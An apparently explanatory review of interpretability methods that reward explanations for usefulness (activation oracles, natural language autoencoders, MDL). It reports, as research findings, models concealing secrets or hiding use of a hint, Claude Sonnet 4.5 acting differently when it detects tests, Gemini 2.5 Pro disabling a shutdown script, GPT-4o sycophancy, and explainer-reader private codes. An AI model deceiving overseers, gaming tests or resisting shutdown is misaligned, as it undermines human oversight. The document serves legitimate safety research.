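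But small studies don't scale easily. In a pilot with paid online workers, two trees had average response times of 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of two to three seconds, so the difference was too small to show which tree was easier. A full search with that many workers would have cost about $1,000. Training a language model to write explanations takes far more scores than that search, so researchers have mostly replaced the people with models.

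### Models as readers

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model called a simulator to score descriptions of single features. The simulator is given only the description and predicts where the feature will be active in new text. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the feature's real activity.

*Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* proposes rewarding the explainer for telling the reader something new. The proposal uses Rational Speech Acts, a theory of communication in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. If x is the input and y is the answer the reader has to guess, Bayes' rule gives

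P(y | x, e) = P(y | x) × P(e | x, y) / P(e | x).

An explanation is useful only if it is more likely to be given when y is the right answer than when it isn't. Suppose a reader thinks a photo is equally likely to show a wolf or a dog. Reading that the animal has four legs doesn't help, because the explainer is equally likely to say so for either animal. But if the explainer mentions snow for 80% of wolves and 20% of dogs, a mention of snow raises the reader's probability of a wolf from 50% to 80%.

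Reinforcement learning would train the explainer by making rewarded outputs more likely. In one version, researchers train a guesser on human explanations, freeze it, and reward the explainer when the guesser is accurate, with a penalty for drifting away from how people explain things. Freezing the guesser makes it harder for the two models to develop a private code in which "snow" means something other than snow. Another version lacks that protection because it trains a single model to produce both the explanation and the answer. The proposal has not been tested in experiments.

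An explainer with access to the answer can earn full reward by stating it, as in "This is a wolf", without explaining anything. One remedy is to hide the question from the explainer.

### Learned interfaces to activations

Huang and colleagues built this remedy into their predictive concept decoder. An encoder reads the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and passes on the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts for each token. A decoder, a lightly modified copy of the same model, receives these concepts and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it passes on have to help with many different questions.

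Most training uses ordinary web text. The language model reads 32 tokens, the encoder passes on concepts from the last 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16. The score is the log probability that the decoder gives to the real text. This rewards concepts that help predict the text, even if the language model doesn't use them. Huang and colleagues also tried rewarding the decoder for matching the language model's own predictions, which is closer to explaining the model, but the results were slightly worse.

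They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, and tested it on three tasks that it had no training for:

- Some prompts trick the model into giving dangerous instructions. When the prompt disguised the request as a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time. All the other methods, including asking the model itself, stayed below 30%.
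- The model received the answer to a hard question as a "top-secret shortcut". Asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever method, while the decoder often revealed the hint.
- When the researchers added a concept to the model's activations, the decoder named it much more often than the model did.

The limit of 16 concepts makes the decoder's answers easier to inspect but can make them worse. For another type of disguised request, removing the limit more than tripled the recognition rate, and the decoder was also best at revealing hints without the limit. During training, the decoder's predictions improved steadily, but the concepts' simulator scores, a measure of readability, levelled off after about 100 million tokens.

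Activation oracles have no such limit. An oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in English. It is scored on the answer, so there is no separate explanation for a reader to use. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The examples included questions about hidden instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and requests for the text just before or after the activations.

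The hardest tests used models fine-tuned to conceal information that never appears in the text. In one, the model outputs hints about a secret word but never the word itself. Although the oracle was trained only on activations from the model before fine-tuning, it identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four tests of this general kind, the oracles matched or beat every alternative tested, including methods that use only the model's outputs.

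In another test, models learned invented biographies, and the oracle had to work out a fact such as someone's favourite food from text that gave only the person's name. It was right about 14% of the time on open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. This shows that oracles can extract information that isn't in the text. But asking the open models directly worked much better, since they answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate uncertainty.

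### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by giving the reader a single task, which is to rebuild the activation from its description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation h into text z, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The verbaliser's reward is

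−‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the activations are rescaled so that only the angle between them matters. The reward is then 0 if the rebuilt activation points in exactly the right direction and −2 if it is at a right angle.

The structure is a sparse autoencoder's, with English in place of the dictionary, but this reward doesn't require the English to make sense. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbaliser to produce another model's summaries of the text that led to the activation. During the main training, a penalty then keeps the verbaliser's choice of words close to what it was after that first stage, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. The researchers therefore choose the style of the explanations,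 and the reward mostly affects their content.

After the summary stage, the rebuilt activations accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the originals. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. The descriptions also became more informative about things the researchers could check, such as a user's occupation. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with an NLA were better at finding the cause of the misalignment than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data that caused it.

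However, a description can identify an activation without revealing much about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an independently developed version by Slava Chalnev, whose descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Picking one of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, so a few incidental details about the text could be enough. Linear probes classified the same activations better than Chalnev's system did.

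Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions become more useful as the reconstruction reward rises. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tracked their scores on several tasks outside the training objective. Every score improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, some kept improving while others stayed flat or fell, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. The NLAs became worse at revealing which period a book came from and which technique the model was using on a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help with reconstruction may have crowded out details that help an investigator.

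Their results also depend on which model reads the explanations. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a book's period, an essay writer's native language or a blogger's age from descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone than Qwen did, so an explanation that helps a weaker model may add little for a stronger one.

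### Tools for tasks not yet seen

One proposal for automating interpretability research would apply the same kind of reward to whole methods. A research agent studies a network and produces a representation of it, perhaps a set of features or circuits. A second agent then uses the representation on new tasks. The research agent's reward depends on how much faster or more accurately the second agent works with the representation than without it. Because the research agent doesn't know the tasks in advance, a trick that suits only one of them would earn little.

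Suitable tasks need answers that take a lot of compute to find by running the network but little to verify. For example, the second agent might have to estimate how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt. Researchers can check this with one extensive search and reuse the result for every method. The proposal rules out using another model as the judge during optimisation, since the research agent could learn the judge's biases instead of learning about the network.

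This is only a design so far, and it has two obvious gaps. The representation only has to help another agent, so people might not be able to understand it. The answers also have to be verifiable, which excludes some of the questions that matter most for safety, such as whether a model is pursuing a hidden long-term goal. Researchers would have to hope that a representation that helps with verifiable tasks also helps with those questions.

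### Useful but false

The strongest objection to all these designs is that a reader can do well with an explanation that misdescribes the network. For example, if a network sums the numbers from 1 to n, a reward based only on the totals can't distinguish the explanation that the network computes n(n + 1)/2 from the explanation that it adds the numbers one at a time.

This can also happen in other ways when the explainer is a language model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that text. The answer may be right even if the model under study never considered the question. A verbaliser may also do some reasoning of its own. This could partly explain why Qwen3-8B learned more from descriptions than from the text, since an NLA trained to describe activations might draw conclusions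 that Qwen had not.

An NLA's claims about the input are easier to check than its claims about what the model is computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations sometimes contain plainly false claims about the input, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description of the model's computation false. If an NLA describes a recipe as being about dogs, the description is probably wrong, but dogs might conceivably play some part in the computation.

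One check is to keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a single verbaliser to three fine-tuned versions of the same model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The verbaliser gave three different answers for the same prompt, so it can't have been relying only on the text. An interface that passes this test for some concepts may not work for others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on fine-tuned models can have blind spots for specific concepts.

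Another check is to intervene on the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The test shows that the words in a description correspond to directions that influence the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because a strong enough push towards "mouse" might work even if the model had no plan.

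Researchers can also look for independent evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Those examples support the explanation much better than the description's fluency or reconstruction score does.

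Huang and colleagues get such evidence from the concepts their decoder uses. Llama's stated reason for refusing harmful requests was usually concern for the user's safety, but the decoder's output mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. However, the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many harmless prompts too, and a comparison with such prompts would make the result easier to interpret. The evidence is better for another example, in which Llama answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder's output and the concepts both pointed to dates, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

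The reward can include a check for truth. Bazzani and Mossing had another model reward claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalise those that were verifiably false. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate and did little harm on most other tests. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which makes false claims easier to avoid. The check also covers only claims about the text, so a false claim about the model's reasoning could still go unpenalised.

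A more demanding test is to predict what would happen if something changed. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge read the NLA's description and decided whether the mark was responsible. The researchers knew the truth because they had also asked the question without the mark. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the NLA helped much. They also cite a study in which several methods based on activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little of this information, but people usually expect an explanation to provide it.

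### Pragmatic interpretability and its critics

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team adopted usefulness as a standard for its own research in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, finding a measurable "proxy task" that tracks progress, and trying the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, but later couldn't say what a smaller but still substantial error meant for anyone using them. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on SAE features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. However, SAEs were good at finding things that nobody was looking for.

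The statement's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, partly because it often detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) uses the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that a simple method can work better than more complicated ones. The intervention made the safety tests more informative, although it didn't explain how the model detects a test.

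*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a similar complaint. The post describes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a chosen metric, and predicts that researchers will come to judge work mainly by the second. Methods that look inside a model take a lot of resources, but under the pragmatic standard they have to compete with less demanding ones such as prompting. The research that survives will then be whatever beats the less demanding methods, even if other work would have taught researchers more.

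The DeepMind team's partial answer is that the task can itself test understanding. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Researchers can also derive a prediction from any explanation and test it. The team acknowledges that optimising too hard for a proxy task will produce methods that fit the task's quirks. A lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching models that openly plan to lie, but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

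Simple methods can also produce understanding. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind team found confusion in its written reasoning about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. The team tested this explanation by changing the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. They didn't need to look at any activations.

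Other critics think the approach is too short-sighted. In the comments on the DeepMind statement, one pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks researchers already do more of this than its value justifies.

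*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* calls for both deeper theory and methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. On safety, it acknowledges that developers found and fixed GPT-4o's extreme sycophancy by studying the model's behaviour and changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part.

Researchers can also use tasks without optimising explanations for them. According to the DeepMind statement, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores a question freely and brings in an objective task mainly at the end, to check its findings. An explanation that passes such a test is more credible than one that researchers optimised for the test, because they had less opportunity to fit the explanation to the task's quirks.

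## Whether a usefulness reward avoids choosing a notion of simplicity

A usefulness reward has no term for simplicity, so it can favour simple explanations only because of the reader's limits. A reader with unlimited computation who receives a network's weights can run the network on any input and predict its behaviour as well as anyone could. No explanation can score higher than the weights for this reader, and a short, clear account that determined the same behaviour would only score the same.

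The same is true of explanations of a single activation. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. By that definition, no explanation could be better than a list of the activation's thousands of numbers, provided the reconstructor could read it. A limit of under 500 tokens rules the list out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the limit also prevents the verbaliser from copying out the whole input, because they train on longer texts. The limit therefore acts partly as a simplicity criterion, though it looks like a technical detail.

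### Different limits favour different explanations

Suppose a network receives 20 bits and reports whether an odd number of them are 1s. One explanation is a sentence stating that rule, and another is a table that gives the answer for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible inputs. A reader with a limit on length has to use the rule, but a reader who can store anything and wants to do as few calculations as possible prefers the table, because the rule takes 19 XOR operations per input and the table takes one look-up.

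The forum post *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes rewarding whole research methods. The proposal limits computation, but in its pseudo-code the research agent's work on its representation of the network doesn't count towards any budget. The reward rises with how much the representation improves the second agent's performance on new tasks and with how many arithmetic operations it saves. The reward doesn't penalise large representations.

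The post's author wants reward functions that "do not pre-specify the form of MDL to be used". Such a reward only has to favour methods that turn out to be useful, so designing it doesn't require a theoretical breakthrough. But the author acknowledges that the penalty on computation may work only if researchers tune its form precisely, which could take too many resources. In a footnote, the author suggests penalising the number of samples instead. Each penalty would favour different representations, just as the two readers of the 20-bit network favour different explanations.

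### The link to description length

For one common kind of reward, the link to MDL is exact. The derivation below uses standard steps but isn't taken from a published source.

Let q(b | e) be the probability that a reader assigns to the network's actual behaviour b after reading the explanation e, and let the reward be log₂ q(b | e). Because codes correspond to probabilities, −log₂ q(b | e) is the number of bits needed to send the behaviour to that reader. This is the second term of the two-part code, with the explanation as the model.

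The first term requires a code for explanations, and a language model is equivalent to one, as *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* notes. If p is a reference language model, then −log₂ p(e) is the description length of e. Subtracting this from the reward gives

log₂ q(b | e) + log₂ p(e) = −[L(b | e) + L(e)],

so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the two-part description length.

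Suppose an explanation has 40 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/8. Each token then takes 3 bits to encode, and the whole explanation takes 120. If the explanation reduces the reader's average loss from 1.0 to 0.7 bits per prediction over 1,000 predictions, it saves 300 bits, for a net gain of 180 bits.

The explanation's length in bits depends on the reference model, so whoever picks that model decides which explanations count as short. A model for which the wording is unusual might give each token a probability of 1/512. The same text would then take 360 bits, for a net loss of 60. The saving depends on the choice of reader, which also determines what needs explaining. If the reader's loss without the explanation had been 0.75, the saving would be only 50 bits.

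The proposal in *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* has this structure, although it doesn't mention MDL. Its ideal explainer favours an explanation in proportion to the guesser's probability of the right answer times the explanation's base rate. The −log₂ of that product is the sum of the code's two terms.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar working system. Its explainer, a version of the language model Qwen 3.6 27B, writes eight candidate explanations for each text. A frozen simulator of human decisions estimates the probability that a person would decide correctly after reading each explanation, and the reward is the log of that probability. A penalty keeps the explainer close to a frozen reference copy of the original model. This copy also converts each explanation into the numbers from which the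 simulator makes its prediction, so one model provides both the code and part of the reader.

### What a KL penalty measures

These systems usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which differs from −log₂ p(e) by an entropy term. If the explainer writes explanation e with probability π(e), then

KL(π ‖ p) = E[−log₂ p(e)] − H(π),

where E is the average over the explainer's outputs and H(π) is their entropy, the amount of randomness in what it writes. An explainer that always writes the same 120-bit explanation has no entropy and incurs a penalty of 120 bits. One that chooses evenly among 2²⁰ wordings, each 120 bits long, incurs 100. (The discount makes sense as coding, since a sender who is free to choose among 2²⁰ wordings can use the choice to send 20 bits of some other message.)

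The KL penalty discourages departures from the reference model's output distribution rather than length itself. If the reference model usually writes five paragraphs, an explainer identical to it does the same and incurs no penalty.

Natural language autoencoders depart further from a true two-part code. Their reference model is the verbaliser from the end of the summary stage, which also receives the activation. Its −log₂ p is therefore the number of bits needed to send the description to someone who already has the activation and so doesn't need the description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the penalty is meant to prevent descriptions that the reconstructor can exploit but a person can't understand.

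The direction of the divergence also matters. *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* measures it from human explanations to the explainer's. If an explainer writes like a person 90% of the time and produces gibberish that no person would write the other 10%, the penalty is log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, in this direction but infinite in the more usual one.

Squared reconstruction error fits the derivation if we treat the reader's guess as the centre of a bell curve, but someone has to choose the curve's width, which determines how many bits of explanation a given improvement is worth. Even the scale of the reward can affect the writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a logarithm to their reward, and informal experiments suggested that removing it would give better-written, more coherent descriptions for the same quality of reconstruction.

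### Why an implicit choice might still be better

Someone who prefers a usefulness reward can accept all of this and reply that it applies to only one kind of reward. A reward for answering quickly, with no reference model, isn't obviously a code length.

A usefulness reward can be rewritten as a code length, but this doesn't show that usefulness depends on some prior notion of simplicity. Given a finite list of explanations with rewards R(e), we can define a distribution p(e) proportional to 2^R(e), and −log₂ p(e) is then −R(e) plus a constant. A critic could call the reward a notion of simplicity on these grounds. But we would have to know every reward before we could write down the code, much like choosing a favourite string and then designing a code that represents it as a single digit. The same construction would work equally well for a reward based on the number of commas.

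An implicit choice also has practical advantages. It can vary by task, so an explanation for editing a network needn't resemble one for predicting its mistakes. Researchers can also learn it from data. Lage and colleagues could time people reading decision trees without knowing what made a tree easy to read. If the reader is a poor stand-in for the people who will use the explanations, researchers can replace it without working out a new formula.

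Still, a researcher can choose a notion of simplicity without noticing. This happens within MDL as well. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes how a model's architecture provides a prior, and how code lengths depend on which hypotheses are simple under that prior. When a language model serves as the reader, its architecture and everything it learned in training provide such a prior.

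For natural language autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly decided in advance what a good short explanation looks like, using instructions in a prompt instead of a formula. To produce the summaries for the first training stage, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features of a text that matter most for predicting what comes next, in order of importance, with about 5 to 15 words for each. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persisted through the rest of training.

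### Changing the reader or the tasks

These choices matter less if the explanations still work when the choices change. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test in which Anurin found that one model's reconstructor could still use descriptions from another model's verbaliser, although the switch lost roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. For scale, reinforcement learning on the open model Gemma-3-27B raised the variation explained from 38% to 71%, so losing that share of the gain would reduce it to between about 51% and 64%.

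That is fairly robust, but Anurin also found that the descriptions were largely summaries of the input, which any language model can read. A person differs from both models much more than the two models differ from each other. A fixed formula would give the same ranking for every reader, but that stability would not have helped the rheumatology specialist who wanted a longer tree.

The choice of tasks can matter more. Suppose the earlier 40-token explanation describes how a network responds to a rare trigger phrase that affects only 5% of the 1,000 predictions. The explanation then saves 0.3 bits on each of 50 predictions, or 15 bits, which is less than its own length of 120 bits. If every test input contains the phrase, it saves 300 bits and is worth including. Researchers who reward average usefulness on ordinary text will tend to miss explanations of rare behaviour, which may be the ones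 a safety investigation needs.

Fixed formulas have the same weakness, since sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition also average over a dataset. With a usefulness reward, researchers can at least add tasks about rare behaviour. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* expects some transfer between related tasks. For example, structures that help an agent estimate a model's best possible performance should also help it tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming or failing at random.

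### Private codes

If researchers train the explainer and the reader together, the two can develop a private code, in which words have meanings that nobody else would give them. In early experiments without the summary stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. A token limit alone doesn't prevent this, because it treats all texts of the permitted length as equally simple.

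A private code can also consist of ordinary sentences. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes. Each text came from a template with slots, so the true content of every activation was known. Dingeto changed one claim at a time in the descriptions and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction depended on false claims, in one case about a detail the network had not yet read.

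To confirm that these were private conventions, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's outputs. In the affected slots, the share of claims the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The new reconstructor still depended on the true claims, so it wasn't simply worse at using claims.

Adding a description-length penalty wouldn't solve this. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to "a red door" and "a blue door", and the explainer and reader swap the meanings of "red" and "blue". The explanation takes the same number of bits and, once the reader has adapted, predicts just as well. Both terms of the two-part code stay the same, so MDL can't distinguish the honest description from the private one.

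Tests based on paraphrasing can miss such a code too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against codes hidden in the exact wording. But a false claim that works as a signal, such as "a red door", would survive translation because its meaning stays the same.

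Dingeto's evidence for private codes comes only from the synthetic texts. In a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, changing a specific claim detectably affected the reconstruction only about 2% of the time. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true figure is probably higher, but the reconstruction seemed to depend mostly on the text's general topic.

Even if researchers freeze the reader, the explainer can still exploit the reader's existing mistakes. Dingeto's own remedy was to train the network under study so that a simple linear probe could read certain content from its activations. In the synthetic setting, the private codes then disappeared with almost no loss of performance. In a small pretrained language model, probes could read the content reliably, but a new verbaliser stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. The remedy also requires researchers to designate the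 content in advance, so they still have to choose part of the vocabulary explicitly.

### Limiting the agent that uses the explanation

A commenter on *Prospects for Alignment Automation* asked whether the proposal needs a limit on the complexity of the second agent, the one that uses the representation. Without a limit, the agent could learn the network's structure in its own weights. The representation could then be a single word identifying the network, and the reward would still be high.

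The post's author replied that the second agent stays fixed and must be able to use the representation without having learned its structure beforehand. That rules out the one-word explanation, but the choice of agent still matters. The agent plays the same role for a representation as a programming language does for a program, so a representation that is short and convenient for one agent may be useless to another. The author also thought the agent should probably have limited access to the original network, which means setting another budget.

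The commenter suggested that a representation must be fairly simple to help a limited agent with many different tasks. This seems plausible, though the author agreed that the result might not be interpretability in the current sense.

The author's forecasts suggest that rewarding usefulness may not be enough. They put 25% on ending up with a collection of task-specific tools that offer no systematic insight, and 15% on methods that only optimise behaviour beating interpretability on every reward. In an appendix, they say that both outcomes seem preventable with a version of ARC's "surprise accounting", an MDL-like way of scoring explanations, or perhaps with a simpler objective based on the length of the representation. The author would therefore consider bringing back an explicit simplicity term.

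### A fixed objective with a practical tolerance

Bushnaq and colleagues start with an explicit objective in VPD, but it doesn't determine how well a decomposition must withstand the removal of supposedly unused pieces. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer, and suggest basing this requirement on what people will do with the decomposition.

For example, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single piece of the decomposition to change which emoticons their model predicts. That edit requires the decomposition to stay accurate under one particular change, whereas combining explanations of thousands of inputs into a general account of how the model closes brackets requires much more. Bushnaq and colleagues would also tolerate a failure that affected only a few inputs.

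They take the same view of circuits that contribute only noise, which an adversary can exploit. They concede that these circuits slightly affect the output, so a description that omits them isn't completely faithful. But that description is far shorter and predicts almost every case they might care about, and they think this is usually worth the small loss of faithfulness.

This is a reasonable answer as long as users choose removals without looking for failures. If a user tries 1,000 removals and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining the output, the chance of any failure is about 1%. An automated agent that searches for removals with large effects does much the same thing as VPD's adversary, and would probably find failures far more often. As more of this research is automated, the practical standard may have to become stricter.

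Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest a way to leave more of the choice to the user. A future version could predict how much accuracy depends on each piece, so one decomposition could provide both short, rough descriptions and long, accurate ones. The user could decide how much detail to include, but the researchers would still have decided what counts as a piece.

Usefulness also influenced the explicit part of the method, because Bushnaq and colleagues chose the frequency penalty largely by trying what worked. A formula can therefore reflect earlier judgements about usefulness, just as a reader can have built-in assumptions about simplicity.

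### What each approach commits to

A usefulness reward avoids a fixed formula for simplicity, which is an advantage when nobody knows the right one. Someone still has to choose the reader, tasks, budget and any reference model, and these choices determine which explanations score highest. Researchers can make the choices openly by recording them before they start and then checking the results with a different reader.

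| Approach | What the researcher fixes | What the approach leaves open | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplicity formula | A code or count, a measure of error, the data, and how much error a shorter description is worth | Whether a particular reader can use the result | Explanations score well but don't help readers |
| Reward from a frozen reader | The reader, tasks, scoring rule, format and budget | Which properties make an explanation useful | The benefit disappears with another reader or new tasks |
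| Reward from a reader trained with the explainer | The same, plus both models' starting points and any reference model and penalty | What the words in the explanation mean | An independent reader can't use the explanation |
| Reward for whole research methods | The distribution of tasks, the second agent, and the penalty on computation | The form of the representation, and whether people can read it | The method helps with the chosen tasks but gives people no insight |
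| VPD with a practical standard of robustness | Rank-one pieces, the penalties and their weights | How much robustness is enough for a given use | A removal that a user wants to make unexpectedly changes the output |
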